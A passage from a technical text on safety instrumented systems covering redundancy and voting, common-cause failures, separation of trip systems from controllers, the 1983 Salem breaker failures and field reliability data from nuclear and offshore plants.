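If one channel isn't reliable enough, engineers can install two and let either of them trip the process, which is called one-out-of-two voting. The trip then fails only if both channels have failed. If the channels fail independently, the chance of that after *t* hours is (λt)², and the average over the test interval is (λτ)²/3. For the vessel, this average is 0.0001, about 86 times lower than with one channel.

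Squaring the single-channel PFD gives (λτ)²/4, which is too low. Both channels are most likely to have failed just before a test, and multiplying their average PFDs does not account for this overlap. Lundteigen and Rausand warn in *Calculation of PFD using FTA* that most software for fault tree analysis calculates the PFD this way.

The same problem can affect the LOPA. If hidden failures build up in the relief valve as they do in the trip, and technicians test both on the same day each year, the true rupture frequency is a third higher than the product of the averages. The vessel would then rupture about once in 86,000 years and miss its target. Testing the two six months apart would bring the frequency slightly below that product without adding tests.

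Real channels do not fail entirely independently, because one cause can disable both. Reliability engineers often represent this with a single number, β, the share of a channel's failures that hit all the channels together. The formulas for one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting become:

PFD (one out of two) = (1 − β)²(λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

PFD (two out of three) = (1 − β)²(λτ)² + βλτ/2

In two-out-of-three voting, the process trips when at least two of three channels call for it. The independent term is three times as large as for one-out-of-two voting, because three different pairs of failures can defeat the trip. The common-cause term has the form of a single channel's PFD, since a shared failure removes all the channels at once. With a β of 5 percent and the vessel's failure rate and yearly test, the results are:

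| Voting | Independent failures | Common-cause failures | Total PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 0.00009 | 0.00044 | 0.0005 |
| Two out of three | 0.00028 | 0.00044 | 0.0007 |

Both arrangements reach the SIL 3 band. But 5 percent of failures now contributes most of the PFD, and the second channel lowers the PFD by a factor of about 17 instead of 86. A third channel that could also trip the process by itself would lower the PFD only from 0.00053 to 0.00044, and further identical channels would lower it hardly at all.

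Lundteigen calculates the PFD of a complete function with three sensors, one logic solver and two valves. It is 0.00075 without common-cause failures and 0.0022 with them, so including them roughly triples the PFD and takes the function from SIL 3 down to SIL 2. (Her text describes this as roughly a doubling within SIL 2, which doesn't match her figures.) More than half of the 0.0022 comes from common-cause failures of the two valves.

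The simple β model also treats two and three channels alike. A Norwegian alternative, the PDS method, doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting, because a shared cause that disables any two of the three channels defeats the trip. That method gives the vessel's three channels a PFD of 0.0012, which is in SIL 2 instead of SIL 3.

Nobody can measure β precisely, because common-cause failures are rare. Typical values run from 1 to 10 percent and rest partly on expert judgement. IEC's standard for machinery includes a checklist in which precautions such as separate cable routes earn points, and the total determines β. Across the typical range, the vessel's one-out-of-two PFD varies from about 0.0002 to 0.001, so calculating it very precisely would be pointless.

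### The price in spurious trips

In one-out-of-two voting, either channel can stop the plant alone. Adding a second channel therefore makes a trip more likely when one is needed, but it also makes spurious trips more frequent. If each channel triggers a trip by mistake once in 20 years, spurious trips happen almost twice as often with two channels as with one, or about once every 10 years.

With two-out-of-three voting, one false signal only raises an alarm. The plant stops if a second channel gives a false signal before technicians repair the first. If repairs take three days, independent failures would stop the plant less than once in 8,000 years. Shared causes would stop it much more often, about once in 400 years if 5 percent of false signals affect all the channels together.

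Engineers can also require two channels to agree before the system trips. This two-out-of-two voting is very good at avoiding spurious trips, but a failure in either channel can prevent a real one.

| Arrangement | PFD | Band | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | SIL 2 | 1 in 20 years |
| One out of two | 0.0005 | SIL 3 | 1 in 10 years |
| Two out of two | 0.017 | SIL 1 | 1 in 400 years |
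| Two out of three | 0.0007 | SIL 3 | 1 in 400 years |

One channel is enough to meet the vessel's risk reduction target. If the owner installs three transmitters anyway, it may well be to avoid losing production to spurious trips. Two-out-of-three voting gives nearly as much protection as one-out-of-two voting, with a fortieth as many spurious trips, but it requires buying and testing a third transmitter.

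IEC requires the specification for each protective function to state the highest spurious trip rate the plant can allow, so designers have to consider false trips as well as missed ones from the start.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formulas assume that λ stays constant, which is reasonable for electronics in the middle of their life. Valves wear, so their failure rate eventually rises. Lundteigen handles this by treating the rate as constant over a shorter period, recalculating it regularly from the plant's own experience, and overhauling or replacing the device once wear dominates.

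They also assume that λ is right, and 0.000002 per hour is low for a whole channel. A Norwegian handbook of offshore failure data gives that rate for a pressure transmitter alone. If the engineers add the rates for one logic solver and one valve from Lundteigen's worked example, the total is 0.0000051 per hour, and the PFD with yearly tests is 0.022. The vessel's trip would then be SIL 1, and technicians would have to test it about every five months to meet the target.

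A manufacturer's figures can make the same trip look far more reliable. Lundteigen cites one transmitter whose certified failure rate is 48 to 63 times lower than the handbook's general rate, partly because manufacturers often leave out failures from installation and use. To discourage optimism, IEC asks for a failure rate high enough to give at least 70 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher, but this helps little if the data omit whole classes of failure.

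The assumption of perfect tests matters just as much. Lundteigen gives 85 to 95 percent as an example of the share of hidden failures that a routine test might reveal. Suppose the vessel's test finds 90 percent and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years:

PFD = 0.9 × λ × 8,760/2 + 0.1 × λ × 87,600/2 = 0.0079 + 0.0088 = 0.017

The 10 percent of failures that the test misses contribute more than the 90 percent it finds, because they can stay hidden ten times as long. The trip drops into SIL 1 even though technicians ran every yearly test on time. Some of these failures are hard to test for. For instance, technicians can close each shutdown valve separately but can seldom close all of a plant's valves at once, so they may not discover that the shared hydraulic supply is too weak to move them together.

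The time the function spends out of service for tests and maintenance also adds to the total, and Lundteigen (2007) includes it as a separate term.

### Faults that no failure rate describes

Even with perfect data, λτ/2 covers only equipment that works at first and fails at a random time. A trip can also be wrong from the start, as the vessel's would be if the analysts had underestimated the fastest pressure rise. It would still pass every proof test, and adding a second channel with the same setpoint would not help. If the fault is in the logic solver's program, adding a second solver that runs the same program would not help either.

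IEC calls these systematic failures. They come from an existing fault, recur whenever the right conditions arise, and can be eliminated only by correcting the design, procedure or whatever else contains the fault. Lundteigen expects them to contribute more to failures in operation than random breakdowns do. Failure rates from the field include some systematic failures, such as those from recurring installation mistakes, but cannot account for an error that is unique to one plant and has not yet caused a failure.

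Critics therefore have good reason to say that a SIL number leaves out design and software errors. The IEC replies that a SIL sets both a PFD and how much care people must take over the hardware, the software and the work itself.

That care includes a minimum amount of redundancy. If technicians tested the vessel's single channel every month, its PFD would be 0.0007, which is in the SIL 3 range. But under one of the two routes that IEC's general standard allows, a SIL 3 function must keep working with one dangerous fault present, which a single channel cannot do. Lundteigen compares such rules to brake pads on the calculation, because designers could otherwise use optimistic failure rates to justify a design that is too simple.

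For systematic faults, IEC prescribes working methods that become stricter as the SIL rises. Engineers must document each step of hardware development at every SIL, and the documentation must be more effective at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Programmers should avoid constructs that are hard to verify, such as recursion and unconditional jumps. From SIL 3 upwards, IEC highly recommends automated checks of the error-prone parts of a programming language. A device's systematic capability is the highest SIL for which such precautions qualify it, provided that people use it according to its safety manual.

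The same concern with verification explains why Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of the general standard as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions. Training data specify a learned function only implicitly, and engineers cannot review the function line by line as they would ordinary code. However, a 2024 ISO and IEC technical report identifies some ways to use AI in safety functions.

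The other part of the reply is the safety lifecycle, which runs from the first concept to decommissioning. Before detailed design, engineers write a specification for each function, including its trip point, response time, test interval, safe state and assumed demand rate. Independent assessors must review the work before start-up and at intervals during operation. Engineers may have to revisit the hazard analysis if a setpoint changes, because the new value could invalidate assumptions used in all the later work.

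These rules address the right problem, since an independent reviewer might question the assumed pressure rise, while a proof test would not reveal an error in it. But the rules do not give a probability of failure from design errors. Following the procedures for SIL 3 is evidence of a manufacturer's care, but it does not establish that the software fails less than once in a thousand demands. The vessel's own record could not establish this either, because at one demand every ten years, even a hundred demands would take a thousand years.

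## Keeping the trip system independent of the controller

The estimate of how often the vessel would rupture multiplies the frequency of controller failures by the chance that the trip fails. It is valid only if a controller failure doesn't also disable the trip.

### What the two systems may share

A fully independent trip system for the vessel would have its own transmitter, wiring, logic solver and shutdown valve, as well as its own power supply, network, engineering software and technicians to calibrate the transmitters. Some of these matter more than others. Sharing a power supply does little harm on the vessel, because the shutdown valve closes when the power fails, but a power failure could disable a trip that has to start a cooling pump.

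The first edition of the IEC's process standard (IEC, 2003) does not require the controller and trip system to be completely separate. If a company doesn't build its controller to the safety standard, it must keep the two separate enough that the controller cannot compromise the trip system. The controller may use the trip system's devices if the company can show that a controller failure would not disable the trip. If the failure of a shared device would itself create a demand on the trip system, the company must also confirm by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable.

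For the vessel, that analysis would probably rule out a transmitter shared by the controller and the trip. Suppose the transmitter sticks at a low reading once in a hundred years. Each time, the controller would open the feed valve and the trip would not act, leaving only the relief valve, which fails once in a hundred demands. From this cause alone, the vessel would rupture once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the company can tolerate. To meet the target, the transmitter would have to stick no more than once in 1,000 years, and that would leave no allowance for any other cause of rupture.

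IEC restricts data entering the trip system more than data leaving it. Operators need to see whether the trip has acted and whether anyone has bypassed it, so status information can go to the control room screens. The controller may write only to specific variables in the trip system, and a check must confirm that the trip system received the right value. A batch plant that makes several products might use such writes to select the trip setpoint for each recipe. Operators must not be able to change the trip system's program from their screens. Engineers change it through a separate interface, which they may have to disconnect during normal running.

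A limit gives little protection if the controller or AI agent it constrains can change it. If operators select bypasses through the controller, for example, a controller fault could stop the trip from working. IEC then treats the controller as safety-related, and the company loses much of the freedom to modify it that separation was meant to provide.

### Two trip systems on one valve

Norwegian offshore platforms have a process shutdown system, which protects individual pieces of equipment, and an emergency shutdown system, which responds to fires, gas leaks and manual commands across the site. Regulations require each to work independently of other systems. Ideally each would have its own valves, but Lundteigen explains that limited space and the number of valves lead companies to share some between the two systems.

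A 2026 guideline from the industry association Offshore Norway sets conditions for a shutdown valve shared by the process and emergency systems. Each system must operate the valve through its own solenoid valve, and the emergency system must still be able to close the shutdown valve if the process system's solenoid valve fails. One way to do this is to put the emergency solenoid valve next to the shutdown valve, where it can release the air and close the valve whatever the other solenoid valve does. The controller receives a signal showing the shutdown valve's position, but the safety function does not depend on that signal.

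This arrangement still works if a solenoid valve or logic solver fails, but if the shutdown valve itself sticks open, neither system can close it. The two systems are therefore only partly independent.

Norwegian rules require two independent levels of protection against overpressure, and companies usually combine a process shutdown system with a mechanical relief valve. The two differ in almost every respect, which engineers call diversity, so few faults could affect both. Where a relief valve is impractical, companies may add a second instrumented system. Lundteigen recommends making it different from the first, for instance by using hard-wired logic instead of a programmable controller.

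### How often equipment fails together

Separate devices of the same type can still fail together. In reliability formulas, β is the share of failures that have a common cause. The offshore industry long based its values of β on expert judgement and data from the nuclear industry.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), mainly from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, supplied field data instead in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, covering three to four years, in meetings of three to five days with each installation's engineers. They counted a common-cause event when similar devices failed for the same reason at about the same time, usually during the same test.

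| Equipment | Devices | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | β in 2013 handbook | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 1,120 | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 228 | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 458 | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Relief valves | 2,356 | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 2,239 | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 5,921 | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
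| Process transmitters | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

Across the seven groups, 211 of 795 hidden dangerous failures, or 27 percent, happened in common-cause events. The new values of β are lower than that because many of the devices that failed together did not back each other up. For example, if two shutdown valves on different pipelines fail for the same reason, that counts as a common-cause event.

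The estimate of β depends heavily on the method. For shutdown valves, counting all 68 common-cause failures out of 279 gives 24 percent. Counting each of the 12 common-cause events as only two failures gives 10 percent. A third method, which considers how many similar devices each event could have affected, gives 16 percent. The researchers settled on 12 percent. These estimates involve judgement, but for every type of equipment, all the methods gave a higher β than the handbook that designers had been using.

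With a β of 5 percent, the vessel's two-channel trip has a PFD of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band. With a β of 12 percent, the PFD is 0.0011, which is in the SIL 2 band, and the second channel makes the trip about eight times as reliable instead of 17 times. A designer using the checklist in IEC's general standard could not have chosen 12 percent, because the checklist gives at most 10 percent for sensors and valves.

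An average may also be badly wrong for a particular plant. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5 percent at one installation to 40 percent at another.

### Why they fail together

Hauge and colleagues attribute the largest share of common-cause failures to design for most types of equipment. For shutdown valves, they attribute 45 percent to design, 35 percent to operation, maintenance and modifications, and 20 percent to the environment. These shares are partly subjective, because many notifications did not record a cause.

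Poorly designed hydraulic connections made 19 shutdown valves close too slowly. Another 11 did not close at all because they were fail-open valves installed where the plant needed fail-closed ones. At one facility, all the shutdown valves on the risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, closed at normal pressure but not at low pressure, when the plant might need them most. Nine level transmitters used a measuring principle that did not suit their vessels.

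Shared supplies also caused problems. During a fire at one facility, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. They drew power from the same hydraulic unit, which technicians had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines.

Staff often replaced failed detectors with the same type, or cleaned and greased a stuck valve, without finding out why the equipment had failed. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test together, and the same six failed again two years later. Nobody investigated the second failure further, so they couldn't know whether the dampers would work the next time.

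Diversity is an obvious remedy, but with more types of device on site, technicians work on each type less often and may make more mistakes. Hauge and colleagues see a good case for diversity in level measurement, where changes in the fluid can cause errors in all the instruments that use the same measuring principle. They expect less benefit for valves and pressure transmitters, whose performance depends less on operating conditions.

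### Salem, February 1983

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, poor maintenance disabled two redundant trip breakers at once. The breakers were wired in series on the power supply that held the reactor's control rods out of the core. Opening either one would have cut the power and dropped the rods.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage device acted when the protection system cut power to it, and the shunt device acted when it received power. An automatic trip signal operated only the undervoltage devices, but the manual trip in the control room operated both.

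On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up at 20 percent power when it lost part of its electrical supply, and the water level in its steam generators fell to the trip setting. Neither breaker opened, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The operators had seen the level falling and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, without realising that the automatic trip had failed. The company restarted the reactor, and on 25 February, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again. The operators tripped the reactor 25 seconds later.

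The company discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when questions from an NRC team led it to re-examine a computer printout. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that the main cause was excessive wear in the undervoltage devices, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance. The plant had no specific maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since they were installed.

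There had been warnings at Unit 2, where one breaker failed a test in August 1982 and one failed to open during a real trip in January 1983. The company then had the devices on Unit 1 cleaned and lubricated under the supervision of a representative of Westinghouse, their supplier. But the work did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations, and it received no quality assurance review because the company's paperwork classed it as unrelated to safety. Both breakers opened correctly on 20 February, two days before they failed together.

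The NRC later estimated that each event had a 0.0023 chance of core damage, or about one in 430. Its model did not fully account for the reactor's low power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that the NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to that time.

The undervoltage devices followed the usual fail-safe principle of acting when power is lost, but that principle does not help when a latch sticks. The shunt devices needed power to work, and the safety analysis did not rely on them. But they opened the breakers because they worked differently from the devices that had failed.

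### What the NRC changed

The NRC's *Issue 75* describes the requirements the agency sent to reactor owners in July 1983. At Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the automatic trip signal now had to operate the shunt devices too. Owners had to test the two kinds of device independently, maintain the breakers, and find the cause of every unplanned shutdown before restarting.

The NRC task force on Salem had proposed a diverse shutdown system for Westinghouse reactors, but some of the NRC's advisers doubted that more equipment was the right answer. *Minutes of the Electrical Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (1983), from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), record the chairman asking how this would fix a problem caused by poor maintenance and management. The staff replied that it would address one aspect and that other programmes would deal with the rest. Diversity makes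 it less likely that one kind of neglect will disable everything, but a company that neglects one device may well neglect another.

The subcommittee also discussed telling operators to trip the reactor by hand whenever they saw a trip signal, without first checking whether the automatic system had worked. One consultant objected that this would hide failures of the automatic system, as had just happened at Salem. Tripping the reactor by hand immediately is still the safer response, provided that someone checks the records before restarting it.

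In 1984 the NRC issued 10 CFR 50.62, a rule on what engineers call an anticipated transient without scram: a fairly common disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically. The rule requires different equipment for different reactor designs:

| Reactor type | Diverse equipment required |
|---|---|
| All pressurised-water reactors | Automatic start of backup feedwater, which removes heat, and automatic shutdown of the turbine |
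| Pressurised-water reactors by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox | The above, plus a second system that cuts power to the control rods |
| Boiling-water reactors | A second system for inserting the control rods |

Boiling-water reactors must also be able to inject a boron solution, which absorbs neutrons, and must automatically stop the pumps that circulate water through the core, which reduces power.

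Westinghouse reactors such as Salem therefore did not have to install a second system for dropping the rods. Their diverse equipment limits the damage if the rods stay out. The rule also requires diversity only from the sensor's output onwards, so the old and new systems may share sensors. A sensor fault could then affect both systems, and the main defence against this is regular calibration and duplicate sensors.

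### Networks and intruders

The Salem breakers failed through neglect. A network creates another way for separate systems to fail together, and an intruder can exploit it deliberately.

In 2010 SINTEF's *Unsatisfactory security systems in use offshore* reported on a study for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, involving three operating companies and three suppliers. The study found that the industry did not work systematically to keep its systems independent. The same manufacturer often supplied both the control and the safety systems, which shared software and user interfaces. Viruses and network storms (floods of messages that overwhelm a network) had already shut down installations. Most installations were unprepared for remote access.

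A decade later, DNV GL's *Cyber security SIS og egensikre komponenter, kommunikasjonsprotokoller* (2020), another report for the regulator, found that companies still usually controlled and maintained emergency shutdown systems from equipment shared with process control. Malware or an intruder could therefore move from the controller to the trip system. About half the plants had maintenance contracts that included security updates, and many safety systems had gone several years without an update. The report draws on interviews with 11 companies, too few to represent the whole industry.

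In 2017, intruders reached the trip system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware affected its Triconex safety controllers, the logic solvers that determine when to shut the process down. Some of the controllers detected an internal fault and went to their safe state, which stopped the process. The resulting investigation uncovered the attack.

The fail-safe design worked, but the controllers tripped because of an internal fault, not because a process measurement had crossed a limit. If the malicious software had run without causing a fault, the plant might have lost its protection with no outward sign until the next demand or proof test. An intruder who also had access to the ordinary controller could create that demand.

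Failure rates are of little use for assessing the risk of a deliberate attack. A calculation of the probability of failure on demand treats simultaneous failure of the controller and the trip system as a rare coincidence, but an attacker may be trying to cause it. The security risk assessment that the IEC added to its process safety standard, IEC 61511, in 2016 covers such attacks, and companies must reduce any unacceptable risk it identifies.

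DNV GL also describes four levels of separation, taken from an ISA technical report. The strictest is an air gap, with no shared network, although a dedicated cable may carry status information. The next strictest is a dedicated link between the controller and the trip system. In the two-zone arrangement, a firewall separates their networks and lets the controller read data from the trip system but not write to it. In the one-zone arrangement, both are on the same network and can share workstations, so the company needs other security measures.

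Norwegian rules also require that operators be able to bring an installation to a safe state from the control room without using any programmable part of the shutdown system, for example by cutting the power to its fail-safe valves. A person still has to notice the danger in time, so the manual shutdown would not protect the vessel against a fault that leaves the operator only eight seconds to respond.

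### One platform or two

Some suppliers now offer control and safety on one platform. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide for companies that buy such systems, distinguishes integrated platforms from common ones. An integrated platform runs the control and trip programs in separate logic solvers on a shared network, sometimes with a shared engineering workstation. A common platform runs both programs in the same logic solver. At the time, integrated platforms were becoming more widespread, but there were still few common ones.

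There are reasonable arguments for putting the controller and the trip system on one platform. Buying them from different manufacturers gives some assurance that they won't share a fault, but often nobody has checked. The supplier of an integrated platform has to address common causes of failure explicitly, for example by using different hardware and software for control and trips, and an outside body certifies the result. Some integrated platforms also detect more of their own faults. SINTEF's field data give the argument some support, because they include failures caused by badly designed hydraulic connections or the wrong type of valve, which separate logic solvers would not have prevented.

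However, those data cannot show that shared logic is safe. Hauge and colleagues left logic units out of their analysis, mainly because the installations did not label them in a way that made failures traceable. A fault in the logic solver can disable every function that runs on it, whereas a stuck valve usually disables only one.

The strongest arguments for full separation concern security and maintenance. The 61508 Association warns that integration increases security risks and that the same people may design, modify and maintain both systems. It prefers separate design teams and calls for separate documents and test procedures, which removes some of the savings from integration. It is also harder to show that a change to the control program cannot affect the trip when both run on a common platform.

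For a plant like the vessel's, separate logic solvers with a read-only link to the controller seem the best compromise. Operators can see the state of the trip on their usual screens, and engineers can retune the controller without touching the trip system. A shared engineering workstation is harder to justify. It saves some equipment and training, but it lets an intruder or a technician who opens the wrong file reach both systems.

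## How trip systems have performed when called on

Engineers can check the probability of failure on demand (PFD) they calculated for a trip against how the trip responded when the process really reached a setpoint, and against its test results. Tests supply most of the evidence because they happen more often than real demands. The vessel's controller causes a demand only once in ten years, but technicians test the trip every year.

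### How plants keep count

Plant computers typically log the time of each alarm, trip signal and valve movement. In a post-trip review, engineers use the log to work out what started the upset and whether each device acted quickly enough. Since Salem, owners of American reactors have had to find the cause of an unplanned shutdown before restarting.

Reactor owners also report these shutdowns to the regulator. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, agency staff read each event report and consider whether the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction), whether the owner had planned the shutdown, and whether something had gone wrong. Some reports leave these points unclear, and the agency's programmes count by different rules, so the programmes' totals do not match exactly.

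In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, Riti (2026) asks the NRC to drop an indicator that counts scrams with complications. Riti notes that NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram, and argues that the main scram indicator already includes these events, that the thresholds have no basis in risk calculations, and that owners keep having to ask what counts as a complication. These are fair points about supervising individual plants, but the main indicator measures how often reactors trip, not how well the trips go. Without the complications indicator, outsiders would have to work out how well trips go from inspection reports.

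Process plants have no comparable public record. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754) gives refineries and chemical plants a common set of indicators in four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count releases of hazardous material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts challenges to the safeguards, including demands on safety systems and excursions beyond safe operating limits. Tier 4 covers how well people maintain the safeguards, such as whether they finish safety-critical maintenance on time.

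Under the practice, Tiers 1 and 2 are meant for public reporting, and Tiers 3 and 4 mainly for a site's own use. A trip that works therefore seldom appears in public figures, while one that fails may appear as a release. Estimating a PFD requires the number of demands as well as the number of failures, and companies usually don't publish the number of demands.

### Reactor trips since 1988

In *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Johnson and Ma (2023) classified the unplanned trips that American reactors reported from 1988 to 2022. Most were "general transients", whose causes did not directly impair the systems that cool the reactor after shutdown. They give rates per reactor critical year, which is one reactor running for a full year. The NRC's indicator instead uses 7,000 critical hours, about a year's operation for a reactor that runs 80 percent of the time.

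| Period | General transients | Reactor critical years | Per critical year | Per 7,000 critical hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2012 | 2,570 | 2,221 | 1.16 | 0.92 |
| 2013–2022 | 437 | 904 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 2022 alone | 34 | 86 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The rate from 2013 to 2022 was less than half the rate of the previous 25 years. Including other events, such as a complete loss of feedwater, raises the 2022 figure to about 0.38 per 7,000 critical hours, although one trip can count in more than one group.

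A more recent tally, *Operating Reactor Scrams* on the trade website NukeWorker, lists 779 scrams since 2011, including 69 in the peak year of 2013 and 19 so far in 2026.

Many of these scrams were not demands on the automatic trip. Operators started 315 of the 779 themselves, in some cases presumably before any measurement had reached a setpoint. The other 464 include spurious trips, which are not demands either. Johnson and Ma's figures don't show how many were spurious, because they group spurious trips with turbine trips and partial losses of feedwater. Idaho National Laboratory's *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* names spurious protection trips as a target for reducing scrams, which suggests that they are common enough to be worth reducing.

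Faulty controllers cause some of the trips. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, attribute 19 unexpected trips between 2016 and 2023, about 5.6 percent of the total, to failures of digital equipment. This figure excludes analogue controllers, so control failures as a whole may account for more. In the study's wider set of event reports, the systems that failed most often included turbine and feedwater controls and the reactor protection system itself.

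Fewer demands make reactors safer even if the protection system gets no better, because halving the number of demands halves the expected number of failures to shut down. But analysts then have less evidence for estimating the system's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

### A failure too rare to count

The NRC estimated the reliability of reactor protection systems from counts of component failures, because too few trips had failed to measure it directly. Its analysts combined the component failures in fault trees, which show what combinations of failures would prevent a shutdown. The *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* covers 1984 to 1995. Its companion studies, the *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and the *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*, cover 1984 to 1998. Each range below covers different designs from the same manufacturer.

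| Reactor maker | Events reviewed | Failures per demand, automatic trip only | Failures per demand, with manual trip as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 15,000 | 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 220,000 |
| Combustion Engineering | 2,400 | 1 in 133,000 to 1 in 154,000 | 1 in 175,000 to 1 in 625,000 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 600 | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 115 million |

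These estimates are uncertain by about a factor of ten. For the older of the two Westinghouse designs, the NRC's 90 percent range runs from one failure in 17,500 demands to one in 172,000.

There have been too few real trips to confirm a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of one in 45,000. Johnson and Ma's 3,007 general transients are a large sample by the standards of safety engineering. But even if the automatic protection had faced a real demand in every one and never failed, analysts could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the PFD was below about one in 1,000. Confirming one in 45,000 the same way would take about 135,000 trips without a failure, which American reactors would need more than 3,000 years to accumulate at the 2022 rate.

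Tests and routine staff tours revealed almost all the component failures. Real trips revealed only two in the Combustion Engineering study and none in the Babcock & Wilcox study. The estimates therefore depend on the equipment behaving in an emergency as it does in a test, and on the fault tree including every important way the system can fail.

Common-cause failures account for about 95 percent of the Westinghouse PFD and about 99 percent or more of the others. Nearly half the Westinghouse figure comes from the two undervoltage driver cards, which pass the trip signal to the breakers. Each redundant train has one card, and if both cards fail, the automatic trip fails too.

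Plant owners' studies and other sources had estimated the PFD at between one in 10,000 and one in a million, a range that contains the NRC's measured result. Most of them treated the trip breakers as the main weakness, as they had been at Salem, but in the NRC's analysis the breakers contributed only 7 percent. That error matters to anyone deciding what to inspect.

The remedy adopted after Salem does not protect against failure of the driver cards. The automatic signal now operates two different devices on each breaker, but NRC's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes both as taking their signal from the same card. A manual trip bypasses the cards, which is the main reason it cuts the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by about 75 percent. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant while the reactor was shut down. Staff found the fault before the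 reactor returned to power. A redesigned card and better procedures have since made a repeat less likely.

The lowest Babcock & Wilcox figures are hard to take at face value. Without an operator, the NRC's best result is 13 times better than one failure in 100,000 demands, the limit of IEC's strictest band. With an operator, it is one in 115 million, assuming that operators fail to trip the reactor by hand once in 100 attempts. That failure rate is a tenth of HSE's figure for responding to an alarm. Pressing a trip button is simpler than diagnosing an alarm, so some optimism is reasonable, but using HSE's figure would make the result about nine times worse. A PFD that small could also easily be dominated by a cause that did not appear in 15 years of data from a few reactors.

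The NRC attributes 80 percent of common-cause events in reactor protection systems to wear or to parts outside their specifications, and 7 percent to design and manufacturing. Hauge and colleagues found that design was the largest cause for most types of offshore equipment. The difference may partly reflect what each study counted, since most of the nuclear events involved degraded parts rather than complete failures.

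These estimates are also becoming outdated as owners replace analogue equipment with digital systems. Liu and colleagues conclude that the available data cannot yet support routine reliability estimates for the digital systems. The databases do not consistently identify the device or record how often it had to act. In one industry database covering 1997 to 2023, the cause was unknown for 433 of 489 hardware failures and 109 of 178 software failures.

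### Shutdown valves on four North Sea platforms

Offshore platforms produce plenty of data on their shutdown valves because the control system records when each valve leaves its open position and when it reaches its closed one. Cameron, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *In-service performance of emergency shutdown valves and dependent operational relationships*, collected these records for 479 valves on four platforms averaging 33 years old. They wanted to know whether a valve closes more slowly after standing open for a long time, as experienced technicians believed, and whether closing it several times in quick succession speeds it up.

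Most of the records were unusable. The researchers required at least seven recorded movements per valve and discarded any closure that took longer than 600 seconds, because they considered that too long to be credible. Only 33 valves passed the screening, and the team studied six of them in detail.

They found little sign of either effect. For the six valves, the correlation between closing time and time spent open ranged from −0.20 to 0.14, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Repeated closures within 24 hours of each other did not consistently make a valve faster or slower. One valve had 602 such series and another had only six.

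Cameron and colleagues report that when a valve fails its timed test, staff often test it again, find that it passes, and return it to service without changing anything. If closing times vary for reasons unrelated to recent use, a pass on the second attempt is not evidence that the first closure fixed the problem. The valve may well be just as likely to close too slowly at the next real demand.

The study does not show how often the valves failed to close in time, because the platforms' operators did not supply the target times. The screening would also have distorted any such count. It excluded closures of more than 600 seconds. Some of these were probably faults in the position switches, but a valve that stuck halfway would look the same in the log. It also excluded valves with fewer than seven movements, and hidden failures can last longest in valves that rarely move.

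For the same reasons, the result is a poor argument for testing less often. It concerns how fast working valves close, while proof tests are mainly meant to find valves that fail to close. Cameron and colleagues also warn against using their findings to extend test intervals beyond accepted practice.

### Measured failure rates against assumed ones

The Norwegian survey by Hauge and colleagues gives a better basis for comparison, because it counted both devices and failures. If every device was in service throughout the survey's three to four years, the rates of hidden dangerous failures were roughly as follows:

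| Device | Failures | Device-years | One failure per device in | PFD with yearly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 3,360 to 4,480 | 12 to 16 years | 0.031 to 0.042 |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 5,240 to 6,980 | 47 to 62 years | 0.008 to 0.011 |
| Relief valves | 148 | 7,070 to 9,420 | 48 to 64 years | 0.008 to 0.010 |

The relief valves failed on demand about as often as the vessel's analysts assumed for theirs, a probability of 0.01. The transmitters' failure rate was also close to the one in the Norwegian handbook of failure data. The shutdown valves did much worse. The analysts assumed one hidden failure in 57 years for the whole channel, from transmitter to valve, but in the field the valve alone failed about four times as often.

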